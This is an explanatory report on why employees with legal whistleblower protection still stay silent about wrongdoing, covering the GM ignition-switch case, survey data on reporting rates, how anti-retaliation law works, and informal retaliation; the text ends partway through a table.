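# Why employees with legal protection still do not report wrongdoing

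## What employee silence is and what legal protection is meant to change

Employee silence means knowingly withholding a concern about work from people who could act on it. Management researchers have treated it as a subject of its own since about 2000. It does the most damage when the concern is about wrongdoing, such as fraud, harassment or a dangerous product. Many laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing, yet many workers who see it still tell no one with the power to stop it. This problem has long existed in carmaking, medicine and finance, and it now also arises in frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

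In one well-documented case, General Motors (GM) for years sold small cars with an ignition switch that could turn itself off on the road, stalling the engine and disabling the air bags. By June 2014, GM had recalled 2.6 million cars, and the switch had been linked to at least 13 deaths. Engineers had understood the fault long before. Center for Auto Safety's *Valukas Dealer Alert* (2016) reproduces part of an investigation for GM by Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor. The excerpt describes an internal document from February 2005 that traced the problem to the switch's low torque, noted that the car might "stall", and proposed advising customers to remove unessential items from their key chains.

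Steven Oakley, a GM employee interviewed by Valukas's team, said he had occasionally used "hot words" such as "stall" to try to get his superiors' attention. He was reluctant to push harder. The business professor Erik Gordon said on PBS NewsHour, the day GM released the findings, that Oakley believed the company had forced out his predecessor for pressing safety concerns. The predecessor, Courtland Kelley, had run an internal auditing program. PLANSPONSOR's *GM Whistleblower Sues After Being "Blackballed"* (2003) reported that Kelley was suing GM under Michigan's 1980 Whistleblowers' Protection Act. Kelley alleged that GM had blackballed him after he threatened to report a defect that could make cars spill fuel.

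The same statute was in force when Oakley held back. It forbade GM to punish him for reporting a suspected violation of the law to a public authority, but he judged his risk by what he thought had happened to Kelley. His account deserves some caution because he gave it in April 2014, nine years after the events, to lawyers working for his employer, when fear of reprisal was also a convenient excuse. He was not completely silent, since he dropped hints, but he withheld the blunt warning that might have forced somebody to act.

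### Silence, voice and whistleblowing

Pinder and Harlos (2001), in *Employee silence*, gave the definition that later researchers quote most often. They described silence as withholding one's genuine assessment of circumstances at work from people "perceived to be capable of effecting change or redress". Psych Safety's *Employee Silence*, a summary of their article, points out that by this definition a worker who complains every evening to family, or every lunchtime to powerless colleagues, is still silent.

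Silence also differs from having nothing to say. Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, excludes people who stay quiet because they lack knowledge or ideas, and includes people who agree aloud while privately disagreeing. Valukas found that people at GM had a name for the second habit, the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting nods at a plan and then nothing happens. While the damaged space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, a NASA engineer named Rocha drafted an e-mail calling it "bordering on irresponsible" not to request outside pictures of the damage. He never sent it, as CBS News reported after NASA released the draft. A manager cannot tell an engineer with an unsent draft like that from an engineer with no worries, so most research on silence depends on what people later say about themselves.

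Voice is the informal raising of a concern or idea with people higher up, in order to improve something. Whistleblowing is the disclosure of an organization's wrongdoing by a current or former member to someone, inside or outside the organization, who may be able to stop it. A report is internal if it goes to a manager, a compliance office or a hotline, and external if it goes to a regulator, legislator, journalist or other outsider. An engineer who tells her director that the company is falsifying test results is therefore both using voice and blowing the whistle.

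The two bodies of research overlap less than that example suggests. Elizabeth Morrison of New York University, who has twice reviewed the research on voice, excludes external whistleblowing from her definition of it. According to Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of her later review, she also considers misconduct the field's largest gap, because the standard questionnaires have no questions about raising harassment or fraud. Findings about which employees offer suggestions to their boss may or may not apply to those who report a crime.

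Silence is also distinct from a low level of voice, or speaking up. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work*, pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of only −0.15 between the two, so how much a person speaks up is a poor guide to how much they hold back. Someone can make many suggestions in meetings and never mention the false invoices. Voice was more strongly associated with the belief that speaking up has an impact, while silence was more strongly associated with a lack of psychological safety, which means not believing that one can speak up in a group without being punished or humiliated.

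### Why people withhold

In 2000, Morrison and her colleague Frances Milliken published one of the two articles that opened the field. According to Knoll, they had noticed that critical issues went unspoken in the organizations where they themselves worked. They wanted to explain why whole workforces stay quiet about things that everyone knows. They called this organizational silence, meaning widespread silence in an organization that is sustained by shared beliefs about speaking up. Their *Sounds of Silence*, a plain account of the idea, describes a chief executive who has no clothes and employees who compliment the outfit and whisper about it behind closed doors. In their model, managers' unspoken assumptions lead to centralized decisions and few channels for upward feedback. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, pointless, or both. The 2000 article offered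 a theory without data, and Knoll observes that later researchers mostly studied individuals and teams, leaving the proposed sequence largely untested.

Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos came to the subject while trying to understand harassment and abuse in the Canadian military. They focused on the mistreated individual and described two states of mind. In quiescent silence, which Knoll calls a state of tension, a person knows that something is wrong and wants to speak, but keeps quiet out of fear. In acquiescent silence, which Knoll calls a state of despair, the person has given up and no longer expects speaking to achieve anything.

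In *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) then sorted silence by motive. Defensive silence is self-protection out of fear, close to what Pinder and Harlos had called quiescent silence. Acquiescent silence comes from resignation. They added prosocial silence, in which a person withholds something to benefit colleagues or the organization. The same behaviour can come from any of these motives, and Van Dyne and colleagues predicted that observers would often misjudge which one was behind it. For example, a manager may think that employees are content when they are afraid to speak.

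Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021) tested these distinctions in *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, giving a questionnaire in 21 languages to 8,222 people in 33 countries. It covered silence motivated by fear, resignation and prosocial concerns, along with a type added later, opportunistic silence, in which people withhold information for selfish reasons such as keeping a knowledge advantage or avoiding extra work. Across the countries, the answers separated into these four motives, as intended.

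The effect of legal protection depends on why an employee stays silent. A promise of protection can reassure an employee who is afraid, but it does nothing for one who no longer believes that anybody listens or who is shielding a friend.

### What forty employees kept to themselves

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) was the first close look at these motives in ordinary workplaces. The researchers recruited 40 full-time employees from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university and interviewed each for 25 to 45 minutes. The employees worked in consulting, finance, advertising, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and had been in their current jobs for four years on average. The researchers asked them whether they had ever felt unable to raise an important concern with someone above them, what the concern was, and what had stopped them,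 then sorted the answers into categories.

Thirty-four of the 40 employees had withheld a concern at least once. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and almost a quarter said they were not comfortable at all. They most often withheld concerns about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (15 people), followed by problems with how the organization worked (14) and pay (11). Eight mentioned ethical or fairness issues, and seven harassment or abuse. Most gave more than one reason for their silence.

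| What held them back | People, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 13 |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 12 |
| Hierarchy or an unsupportive culture | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Feeling that speaking up would make no difference | 10 |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing the job or a promotion | 9 |
| Worry about upsetting or harming someone else | 8 |
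| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 8 |

Fewer people cited fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, than fear of being labeled negatively or of damaging relationships. Punishment is the harm that employment law handles best. The ranking means little in such a small sample, because only three more people cited fear of a label than fear of punishment. It is safer to conclude that several motives were common and none dominated.

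One interviewee, a woman in sales and trading, said that she and other women at her firm did not complain about sexual harassment because people in the industry were quick to attach labels. American civil rights law forbade her employer to punish her for such a complaint. Milliken and colleagues speculated that people like her may expect coworkers to stop trusting a "troublemaker" and leave her out of discussions. She would lose the cooperation she needs to do her work, and her performance and chances of promotion would suffer. Her employer could then point to a real decline in her work.

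Many had learned this, as Oakley did, by watching what happened to others. Of the 34 who had kept quiet about an issue, 26 believed that colleagues knew about it and were also uneasy about raising it.

The study is limited because its interviewees were fairly young and were recalling past events. It also reports the reasons for silence on all topics together, so the figures cannot show why the eight people with ethical concerns stayed quiet. Much of what the 40 withheld, such as concerns about a slack colleague or a clumsy workflow, falls outside whistleblower laws.

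### How an anti-retaliation law works

An anti-retaliation law forbids employers from punishing workers for protected disclosures and offers a remedy if they do so anyway. Statutes differ, but a claim usually goes through four steps, which Michigan's act illustrates.

1. **Protected disclosure.** The worker must have reported the kind of matter the statute covers, to a recipient the statute recognizes. Michigan's act protects good-faith reports of actual or suspected violations of law to a public body, and extends to a worker who is about to make one. Calvin West, a maintenance supervisor at GM, reported an assault to the police. Had Oakley merely pressed his own superiors harder, the act would not have covered him, though some other statutes do protect internal reports.

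2. **Adverse action.** The employer must have done something to the worker that the law counts as punishment. Dismissal, demotion and pay cuts qualify most clearly. These are formal retaliation, which leaves a record. Informal retaliation, such as exclusion, cold treatment, worse assignments or a damaged reputation, leaves little record and is harder to bring before a court.

3. **Causal link.** The worker must show that the employer acted because of the disclosure. The Michigan Bar Journal article *Whistleblowers' Protection Act* (2009) explains that the state's courts borrowed their method from civil rights cases. Once the worker has made out a basic case, the employer can offer a lawful reason for what it did, and the worker must then show that the reason is a pretext. West's claim failed on causation. The decision, which Casemine's *Establishing Causation in Whistleblower Retaliation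 Claims* discusses, requires more than a coincidence in time between the report and the punishment.

4. **Remedy.** If the worker wins, the court can order the employer to give back the job, pay lost wages or compensate other losses.

All of this happens after the employee has spoken up and suffered for it. The law can affect silence only through what an employee expects while she is still deciding whether to report. She may expect the threat of a lawsuit to deter her employer from retaliating, or expect a court to repair the damage if her employer retaliates anyway.

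### Five conditions for a report

Some people report with no protection at all, and others would stay silent under any statute. For the law to turn a silent employee into one who reports, five things have to be true of her:

1. She recognizes what she has seen as a matter the law covers. An engineer who thinks of a stalling car as a nuisance for customers has no reason to think about whistleblower statutes.
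2. She knows that the protection exists.
3. She expects it to prevent or repair the harm she fears. If she fears a reputation as a troublemaker, a right to back pay may not reassure her.
4. She expects the report to have an effect. The opposite expectation, that a report will change nothing, is a futility belief.
5. Neither loyalty nor the expectation that someone else will act holds her back. Loyalty can be to colleagues or to the employer, and it grows with organizational identification, the degree to which a person treats membership of the organization as part of who they are.

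Because all five conditions must hold together, moderate weakness in each adds up. If, for illustration, each condition held independently for 80 percent of employees, only about a third would meet all five. Legislators can influence the first three conditions by widening a statute's coverage, publicizing it and strengthening its remedies. They have much less influence over whether managers listen or what employees feel they owe their coworkers.

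The rest of this report examines whether these conditions hold, including inside frontier AI labs, which a later section covers. It starts with the reporting rate: among people who observed misconduct, the share who say they reported it.

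## How much observed misconduct goes unreported

In large surveys, many employees who see misconduct do not report it, but the share varies. It was 57 percent in one leading US survey and 36 percent in another. Part of the gap comes from how researchers define misconduct, ask about it and decide what counts as a report.

### Surveys of the general workforce

In May 2024, Gallup surveyed a nationally representative sample of 21,543 US employees. According to Kemp, in *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved*, 23 percent had personally seen, or had first-hand knowledge of, unethical behavior by a colleague or manager in the past year. Of those, 43 percent said they had reported it, directly to someone in the organization or through an anonymous tip. Employees at all levels encountered such behavior at similar rates, but 55 percent of the leaders and managers who did reported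 it, compared with 39 percent of other employees. Reporting may be safer for leaders and managers, and it is also part of their job, since a manager who learns that a subordinate is cheating on expenses has to do something about it.

*The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) reports that 46 percent of the US employees surveyed had observed misconduct, and 64 percent of those had reported it. These are the latest US figures from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a membership organization for people who run corporate ethics programs, which has surveyed employees since 1994. ECI questioned 2,845 people at for-profit companies between August 2022 and January 2023, recruiting them from online panels of people who had signed up to answer surveys. It asks about 21 specific kinds of misconduct, including favoritism in hiring, theft, sexual harassment, bribery and falsified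 financial reports.

In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), the reporting rate was 64 percent in 2013, 75 percent in 2017, 71 percent in 2020 and 64 percent in 2023. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall since 2017, because about 1,300 people in the latest sample had observed misconduct, which gives the reporting rate a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Changes in method are harder to rule out. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), a press release that apparently describes the 2017 data, gave a reporting rate of 69 percent, six points below the figure ECI now gives for that year. ECI has since revised its questions and begun to calculate misconduct from a list of specific types, which may account for the difference.

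By contrast, reporting rose in *Ethics at Work 2024*, the Institute of Business Ethics' survey of more than 12,000 working adults in 16 countries. Twenty-five percent had been aware of misconduct at work in the last year, and 64 percent of them spoke up, compared with 57 percent in 2021. In the UK, 18 percent of employees had been aware of misconduct, which the institute describes in its UK results as conduct that employees thought violated the law or their organization's ethical standards. Of those employees, 63 percent had raised it with management, with another appropriate person or in some other way, up from 55 percent in 2021. Reporting rates fell in one survey and rose in another over roughly the same years, so there is little basis for saying that employees in general have become more or less willing to report.

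The largest dataset belongs to Ethisphere, a company that sells ethics assessments to employers. Its *2024 Ethical Culture Report* (2024) draws on nearly two million responses from staff at more than 300 companies, collected between April 2020 and March 2024. Half of those who had observed misconduct had reported it. The report's headline figure is that 15 percent of employees witness misconduct each year, but only 5 percent said they had witnessed any. The headline figure also counts the 9 percent who were unsure or declined to answer. The *2025 Ethics & Compliance Report* (2025), based on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, again found that half of witnesses had not reported. Samples this large have almost no sampling error, but their size does not make them representative, because the companies chose to have their ethical culture measured. In the 2024 dataset, companies could also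 change or remove questions.

The reporting rate is a percentage of the employees who saw misconduct, not of all employees. Multiplying the share of employees who saw misconduct by the share of those witnesses who did not report it gives the share of all employees who stayed silent. Gallup's figures imply that out of every 100 employees, 23 saw unethical behavior, 10 reported it and 13 did not. ECI's figures imply that 46 saw misconduct, 29 reported it and 17 did not.

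| Survey | Saw misconduct | Of those, reported | Silent witnesses per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp (Gallup), US, 2024 | 23% | 43% | 13 |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US, 2022–23 | 46% | 64% | 17 |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries, 2024 | 25% | 64% | 9 |
| Institute of Business Ethics, UK, 2024 | 18% | 63% | 7 |
| Ethisphere, client companies, 2020–24 | 5% | 50% | 2 to 3 |

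The Gallup and ECI reporting rates are 21 points apart, but the two surveys imply similar numbers of silent witnesses. ECI's number is slightly higher despite its higher reporting rate, because it finds twice as many witnesses. An employer that compares its own reporting rate with one of these benchmarks could therefore misjudge how much misconduct goes unreported. If 10 percent of a company's staff see misconduct and half of them report it, 5 percent of staff are silent witnesses, compared with 10 percent at a company where 40 percent see it and three-quarters of them report it.

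### Federal employees and four decades of surveys

None of these surveys separates legally protected workers from unprotected ones. Surveys of US federal employees give more direct evidence of how often protected workers stay silent. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 forbade agencies to retaliate against employees who disclosed lawbreaking, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial danger to the public. Congress strengthened this protection in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. In 1980, 1983, 1992 and 2010, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, asked employees about wrongdoing.

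The first survey went to about 13,000 randomly chosen employees of 15 departments and agencies in December 1980, and 8,592 replied. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) reports that 45 percent said they had observed illegal or wasteful activity in the previous 12 months, and 70 percent of those had reported it to no one. The Board repeated the main questions in 1983 with a sample from the whole executive branch. Far fewer people said they had observed such activity, but the Board's chairman told Congress that there had been "no measurable progress" in getting witnesses to report it.

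The situation had improved by late 1992. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (1993) found that 18 percent of the 13,432 employees who replied had observed illegal or wasteful activity, and half of those employees had reported it.

| Year of survey | Replies | Saw illegal or wasteful activity | Of those, reported | Silent witnesses per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
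| 1980 (15 agencies) | 8,592 | 45% | 30% | 32 |
| 1983 | 4,897 | 23% | 30% | 16 |
| 1992 | 13,432 | 18% | 50% | 9 |

The rise from 30 to 50 percent came after the 1989 act, which the Board suggested as one possible cause, along with new programs in many agencies that invited employees to identify problems. The surveys cannot separate the effects of the two because there was no comparison group of similar employees without the act. The mix of witnesses may also have changed. If the people who dropped out of the count after 1983 mostly had vague complaints about waste, the remaining witnesses would have had stronger cases to report. Even after the rise, half of those who saw wrongdoing in 1992 did not report it, 14 years after Congress first protected them.

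The most recent comparable survey appears to be the one from 2010, which about 42,000 employees completed. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), 11 percent of them had observed illegal or wasteful activity, and 35 percent of those observers said they had not reported it, down from 40 percent in 1992. The other 65 percent included people who had told only a relative, a friend or a coworker, because the question counted that as reporting. The share who told their immediate supervisor fell from 36 percent in 1992 to 33 percent, and the share who told a higher-level supervisor stayed at 20 percent. The Board concluded that employees were doing less "venting to equally powerless people" but were hardly more willing to take action that could bring change. The true reporting rate in 2010 was therefore probably still close to half.

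The Board surveyed federal employees again in 2021, but none of the questionnaire's listed major sections, which include sexual harassment and prohibited personnel practices, is devoted to observing and reporting wrongdoing (Merit Systems Protection Board, 2025). More recent evidence concerns employees' expectations about reporting. In a survey that the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service released in March 2026, only 22.5 percent of federal employees were confident that they could report a suspected violation without retribution.

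### Why the rates differ

The word "misconduct" covers very different things. Gallup's "unethical behavior" ranges, in Kemp's description, from disparaging a coworker to securities fraud. The Board asked about illegal or wasteful activity, and waste made up much of what it found. People report some of these things far more readily than others. In 1992, 78 percent of federal employees whose most serious observation was a danger to public health or safety had reported it. The rate was 52 percent for a badly managed program, 37 percent for stolen federal property and 35 percent for the use of an official position for personal benefit. The rate for bribes and kickbacks was also 78 percent, but that figure is based on only a handful of answers because so few people had seen any. A survey that picks up more petty theft and fewer safety hazards will show a lower reporting rate even if people are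 just as willing to report.

Employees also mention more misconduct when a survey lists specific types than when it asks a general question. An employee who is asked whether she has seen anything unethical may not think of the manager who hired his nephew. She is more likely to mention it if the list includes "improper hiring practices." The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Global Business Ethics Survey*, which covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries, listed 26 types, and in the median country 65 percent of employees had observed at least one. The Board's surveys may show the same effect in reverse. Its 1983 questionnaire gave the subject less space than the 1980 one, and in the agencies that took part in both, the share of employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity fell from 45 to 25 percent. Wrongdoing itself is unlikely to have fallen so far in under three years.

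Lists can raise the reporting rate too. If a survey pools the types of misconduct, an employee who saw four kinds and reported only one may count as someone who reported. ECI pools the types, and its figures are consistent with this effect. Between 2017 and 2023, its overall reporting rate fell by about 15 percent, from 75 percent to 64 percent, while the rates for 11 separate kinds of misconduct, including bribery and falsified financial reports, each fell by between 25 and 42 percent. That could happen if many people stopped reporting one kind of misconduct but still reported another.

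Surveys also differ in what they count as a report. The Board's 50 percent reporting rate for 1992 excludes people who told only friends, family or coworkers. The Board notes that including them would have raised the rate to 62 percent. Only the stricter count fits the definition of silence. The Institute of Business Ethics accepts a concern raised through "any other mechanism", a looser standard than Gallup's, which counts only reports made to someone in the organization or submitted as anonymous tips.

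The surveys also differ in who answers them. Members of online panels volunteer, often for small rewards, and some may answer carelessly. Employees answering their own company's questionnaire may give false answers because they doubt that it is anonymous. This could help explain why only 5 percent of Ethisphere's respondents said they had observed misconduct and nearly twice as many were unsure or would not say. Ethisphere also found that, among employees who saw misconduct, 38 percent of those who declined to state their gender had reported it, compared with 46 percent of men and 48 percent of women. Those who declined may have been guarding their identity. If people who are afraid to report misconduct are also afraid to answer the survey, the surveys that employers commission will understate how much observed misconduct goes unreported.

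The recall period explains little of the difference between these surveys, since all of them ask about roughly the past year. It would matter in a comparison with studies that set no time limit, such as the interviews by Milliken and colleagues. A survey with a one-year window also counts some people as non-reporters who will report later, such as an employee who discovered a fraud last week and will report it next month.

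### Silent witnesses and unreported incidents

Gallup's survey counts witnesses, not incidents, so it does not establish the claim in its article's title that most unethical behavior goes unreported. If five accountants notice the same false invoice and one tells the auditor, the reporting rate among witnesses is 20 percent, yet the company knows about the invoice. Suppose three people saw each incident and each decided independently whether to report it. At Gallup's reporting rate of 43 percent, about 19 percent of incidents would go entirely unreported.

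Real witnesses influence one another, so the true figure could be much higher. However, some do stay silent because a report already exists, a reason given by 12 percent of those who had not reported in the Board's 1992 survey. Ethisphere makes the same questionable inference as Gallup when it estimates that a company with 10,000 employees should expect 500 to 1,500 incidents a year, half of them unreported. The Board, by contrast, warned readers not to treat its percentages as a measure of how much fraud or waste had occurred. Several employees might have seen the same act, and one employee might have seen the same kind of act many times.

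These surveys also do not check whether the conduct was in fact wrong. The Board left that judgment to its respondents. In 1992, 35 percent of observers named a badly managed program as the most serious thing they had seen, and 70 percent of those said that it had occurred outside their own workgroup, where they may not have known the reasons for a decision. One respondent gave the promotion of women and minorities to meet equal-opportunity goals as an example of abuse. The Board repeated the caution about its 2021 survey on prohibited personnel practices, writing in a newsletter that "we cannot use it to state what actually happened" (quoted in Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021*, 2023).

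This uncertainty affects the reporting rate in both directions. Some silent witnesses were probably right to say nothing, because they had misread an ordinary decision. Other employees saw real wrongdoing but took it for normal practice and answered "no" when a survey asked whether they had seen any, so the survey did not count them as witnesses. The Board acknowledged in 2011 that it could not teach every respondent the legal definitions of wrongdoing. Its reporting rates therefore include complaints that the law would not have protected.

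The surveys also rely on people's own accounts of whether they reported. Because reporting misconduct reflects well on them, some respondents may remember an informal complaint to their boss as a formal one. Surveys of current staff also miss people who reported and then resigned or lost their jobs. Exaggeration would make the reporting rate too high, while missing these former employees would make it too low, and the published figures don't show which effect is larger.

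### The reasons that silent witnesses give

Most of the surveys ask people who did not report why they kept quiet. Two common answers are that nobody would act on the report and that the employer or a colleague would punish the person who made it.

| Survey | Expected no action | Feared retaliation or for their job |
|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1980 | 53% | 19% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 1992 | 59% | 33% |
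| Ethisphere, 2020–24 | 48% | 48% |
| Kemp (Gallup), 2024 | 22% | 20% |
| Institute of Business Ethics, 16 countries, 2024 | 34% | 34% |
| Institute of Business Ethics, UK, 2024 | 42% | 40% |

The percentages depend heavily on the questionnaire. Ethisphere and the Board let people choose several reasons from a long list, which raises every percentage. Comparing reasons within each survey is more informative. In every survey, at least as many people chose the expectation that nothing would happen as chose fear. Gallup also found that 9 percent had reported a concern before and had a bad experience.

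Fear may not be the weaker motive, because questionnaires often divide it among several answers. In the Board's 1992 questionnaire, 33 percent of silent federal witnesses said they were afraid of retaliation, 28 percent that reporting was too great a risk for them, and 20 percent that someone might disclose their identity. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added, but together they must cover at least 33 percent. Among Ethisphere's silent witnesses, 34 percent worried about staying anonymous, 34 percent said the person they would have reported was senior, and 25 percent feared for their reputation. Ethisphere treats all of these as signs of a fear of retaliation. If that is right, fear may be the more common motive among its respondents.

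In the federal surveys, by far the most common reason for staying silent was the expectation that nothing would be done. This would fit with legal protection having eased fear, but the surveys do not show that fear became less common among those who stayed silent as protection grew stronger. The share who cited fear was higher in 1992 than in 1980, although Congress had strengthened the law in between. That increase may not be real, because the two surveys covered different agencies and the earlier one came only two years after the original act.

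Other reasons were less common. In 1992, 15 percent of silent federal witnesses thought they lacked evidence, 14 percent did not know whom to tell, 10 percent did not want to get coworkers or supervisors into trouble, and 6 percent thought the matter was not serious enough. Among Ethisphere's silent witnesses, 19 percent were unsure whether the misconduct was significant enough to report and 13 percent worried about harming their team. Only 0.3 percent said the misconduct did not concern them, but few people would admit to indifference. People also gave all of these reasons afterwards, to explain a silence they may regret.

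### What people say they would do

Employees are much more likely to say they would report misconduct than to report it when they see it. Ninety-three percent of Ethisphere's respondents said they would be willing to report misconduct, compared with the 50 percent of witnesses who had done so. Gallup found a similar gap. Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* reports that nine in ten employees in a 2020 survey said they would report unethical behavior, while a later analysis found that only four in ten of those who knew of any had reported it.

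Federal employees were also more likely to say they would report wrongdoing than witnesses were to report it. In 1992, 92 percent said they were somewhat or very likely to blow the whistle on a contractor or vendor, 76 percent on a coworker in their own group and 69 percent on their immediate supervisor. By comparison, 50 percent of actual witnesses reported what they saw.

These comparisons probably exaggerate how far individuals fall short of their intentions. All employees are asked whether they would report misconduct, but only those who witnessed it, about one in 20 in Ethisphere's data, are asked whether they did. Witnesses are more likely to work in troubled departments under bad managers, and they might have made more cautious predictions if asked beforehand. Reasons for silence also differ between employees who expect not to report and those who have already stayed silent. Among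 employees who said they would not be willing to report in future, 34 percent doubted that anyone would take corrective action, compared with 48 percent of those who had seen misconduct and not reported it.

An experiment can avoid part of this problem by putting many people in the same situation. For *To defy or not to defy* (2012), Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange invited 149 students at a university in Amsterdam to a laboratory one at a time. A stern researcher told each student about a sensory deprivation study in which participants had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, and the researchers had refused. He said he wanted to repeat the study with students, and asked the participant to write an enthusiastic message urging fellow students to take part, without mentioning the harm. The next room had a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to the university's research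 committee if the participant thought it unethical. The researcher then left the participant alone for several minutes.

The psychologists also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Actual behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Write the message as asked | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refuse | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Report the study to the committee | 64.5% | 9.4% |

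Nearly two-thirds expected to blow the whistle, but fewer than one in ten did. The participants had no salary or promotion to lose, and they could fill in the form while the researcher was out of the room. Fear of losing a job, the harm that anti-retaliation law addresses most directly, cannot explain why so few reported. Pressure from a confident authority and lack of time to think are more likely causes. An employee who learns of a fraud usually has weeks to consider it, can ask others for advice and may know the victims, so the gap between expected and actual reporting could be smaller at work. The students also knew that the committee was still deciding whether to approve the study, and some may have left the decision to it.

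## Fear of retaliation that leaves no record

Many employees who witness misconduct and stay silent say they feared retaliation. Anti-retaliation laws deal best with punishments that leave a record, such as dismissal, but people who report misconduct mostly describe other kinds, such as coworkers who stop speaking to them. Employees also often expect to suffer for speaking up even when nobody has threatened them.

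### Formal and informal retaliation

Formal retaliation leaves a record, but a manager who wants to punish an employee can often get similar results informally.

| What the employee loses | Formal retaliation | Informal retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Her job | Dismissal | Isolation until she resigns |
| Influence | Demotion | No more invitations to the meetings that matter |
| Income | Pay cut | Dull assignments that lead to smaller raises |
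| Trust | Written warning | Closer daily scrutiny of her work |
| Work at other companies | Bad written reference | Private warning to another employer |

Suppose an accountant reports a false invoice, and her manager then stops inviting her to the weekly planning meeting. No document shows a decision to exclude her, and the manager can say the meeting had grown too large. If her work suffers, her next appraisal will record the decline but not the exclusion that caused it.

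Some of the damage happens outside the company. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) distinguishes retaliation by the organization from retaliation by the public, which may treat whistleblowers as spies, squealers or people with a grudge. *Intention without action?* (Oelrich, 2021) adds that some employers portray whistleblowers as mentally unstable. Prospective employers can hear about such a reputation. In a specialty with few employers, one private warning from a former manager could close off much of the job market, and the applicant might learn only that the company had hired someone else.

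### How often reporters perceive retaliation

ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024) found that 49 percent of US employees who reported misconduct believed that someone had retaliated against them. They make up about 14 percent of all US employees.

| Most common forms of retaliation, US, 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Other employees ignored them | 25% |
| Their supervisor ignored them | 24% |
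| They received unfavorable work assignments | 24% |
| Other employees verbally abused them | 23% |
| Their supervisor excluded them from decisions or work | 21% |

ECI does not specify whether these are shares of everyone who reported or only of those who perceived retaliation. Either way, dismissal, demotion and pay cuts were not among the top five forms. A work assignment may leave a record, but not one that identifies it as a punishment. Two of the five forms come from coworkers, who may be acting without instruction from the employer.

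Informal retaliation is probably more common because it is easier. Anyone in an office can ignore a colleague, but only a manager can dismiss her, and dismissing her soon after she reports wrongdoing risks a lawsuit. Legal protection may therefore lead some employers to punish employees informally instead of formally. ECI's figures cannot show whether this happens, because they include no comparison group of similar workers without legal protection.

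Earlier research by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) found that the first acts of retaliation came within three weeks of a report and that more usually followed over the next 12 months or longer. An employee who complained in January may therefore find it hard to connect a dull assignment in November with her complaint. ECI advises employers to watch for indirect signs that coworkers have shut out someone who reported, such as more sick days or a drop in her e-mail traffic.

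*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers* (Rehg, Miceli and colleagues, 2008) found a similar mixture in a survey of military and civilian staff at a large US military base. According to INFORMS, the society that publishes the journal, 15 percent of those who described retaliation had received a poor performance appraisal. Fourteen percent described tighter scrutiny of their daily activities, 12 percent verbal harassment or intimidation, 11 percent coworkers who would not socialize with them, and 10 percent colleagues or managers who withheld information they needed for their work. Of these, only the appraisal, which the employer writes, would reliably leave a record.

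### Who suffers retaliation

The base had 9,900 employees, two-thirds of them civilians. Of the 3,288 who answered the survey, 37 percent had observed wrongdoing in the previous year. Rehg and colleagues asked whether women suffered more retaliation than men and whether power inside the organization protected those who reported.

Women perceived more retaliation than men. Men with little power in the organization suffered more retaliation than powerful men, but rank did not protect women. Women also suffered more retaliation when the wrongdoing was serious or affected them directly. For both sexes, retaliation was worse when other people did not support the whistleblower.

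A single survey cannot show whether colleagues' support deters a vindictive manager or whether colleagues desert a whistleblower once the manager has made his displeasure clear. Two-thirds of the staff did not reply, and people who had suffered retaliation might have been especially eager or especially afraid to answer.

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers control who objects and how. Whistleblowers Blog's *Research points to gender disparities in whistleblower retaliation* describes one by Kundro and Rothbard in which the person who raised a moral objection was called either "Kate" or "Kevin". Penn Today's *Female whistleblowers face more retaliation* reports that women faced more retaliation at all levels of power, which agrees with the finding from the military base. The gender difference disappeared when the objector presented the complaint as concern for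 the company's interests.

Women at the base who had suffered retaliation were more likely to blow the whistle again, this time outside the organization, while men were not. If retaliation only frightened people, it should have made further reports less likely. These women may have become angry, concluded that internal reporting was useless, or decided that they had little left to lose.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran pooled earlier studies and concluded that features of the whistleblower's situation might be the best predictors of retaliation. If so, an employee estimating her own risk would learn more from how much support she has than from her age or length of service, though she may not know how much support she has until after she has reported.

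### Fear without a threat

Kish-Gephart, Detert and colleagues (2009) argue in *Silenced by Fear* that employees often stay silent without weighing the costs and benefits of speaking up, although many accounts of silence assume that they do. They base this theory on research in evolutionary psychology, neuroscience, sociology and anthropology. They classify silence by how much time the employee has to respond and by how intense the fear is, which depends on how severe and immediate the threat seems.

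| | No time to respond | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Intense fear** | Automatic freezing, without any choice | Quick recognition of the situation as dangerous |
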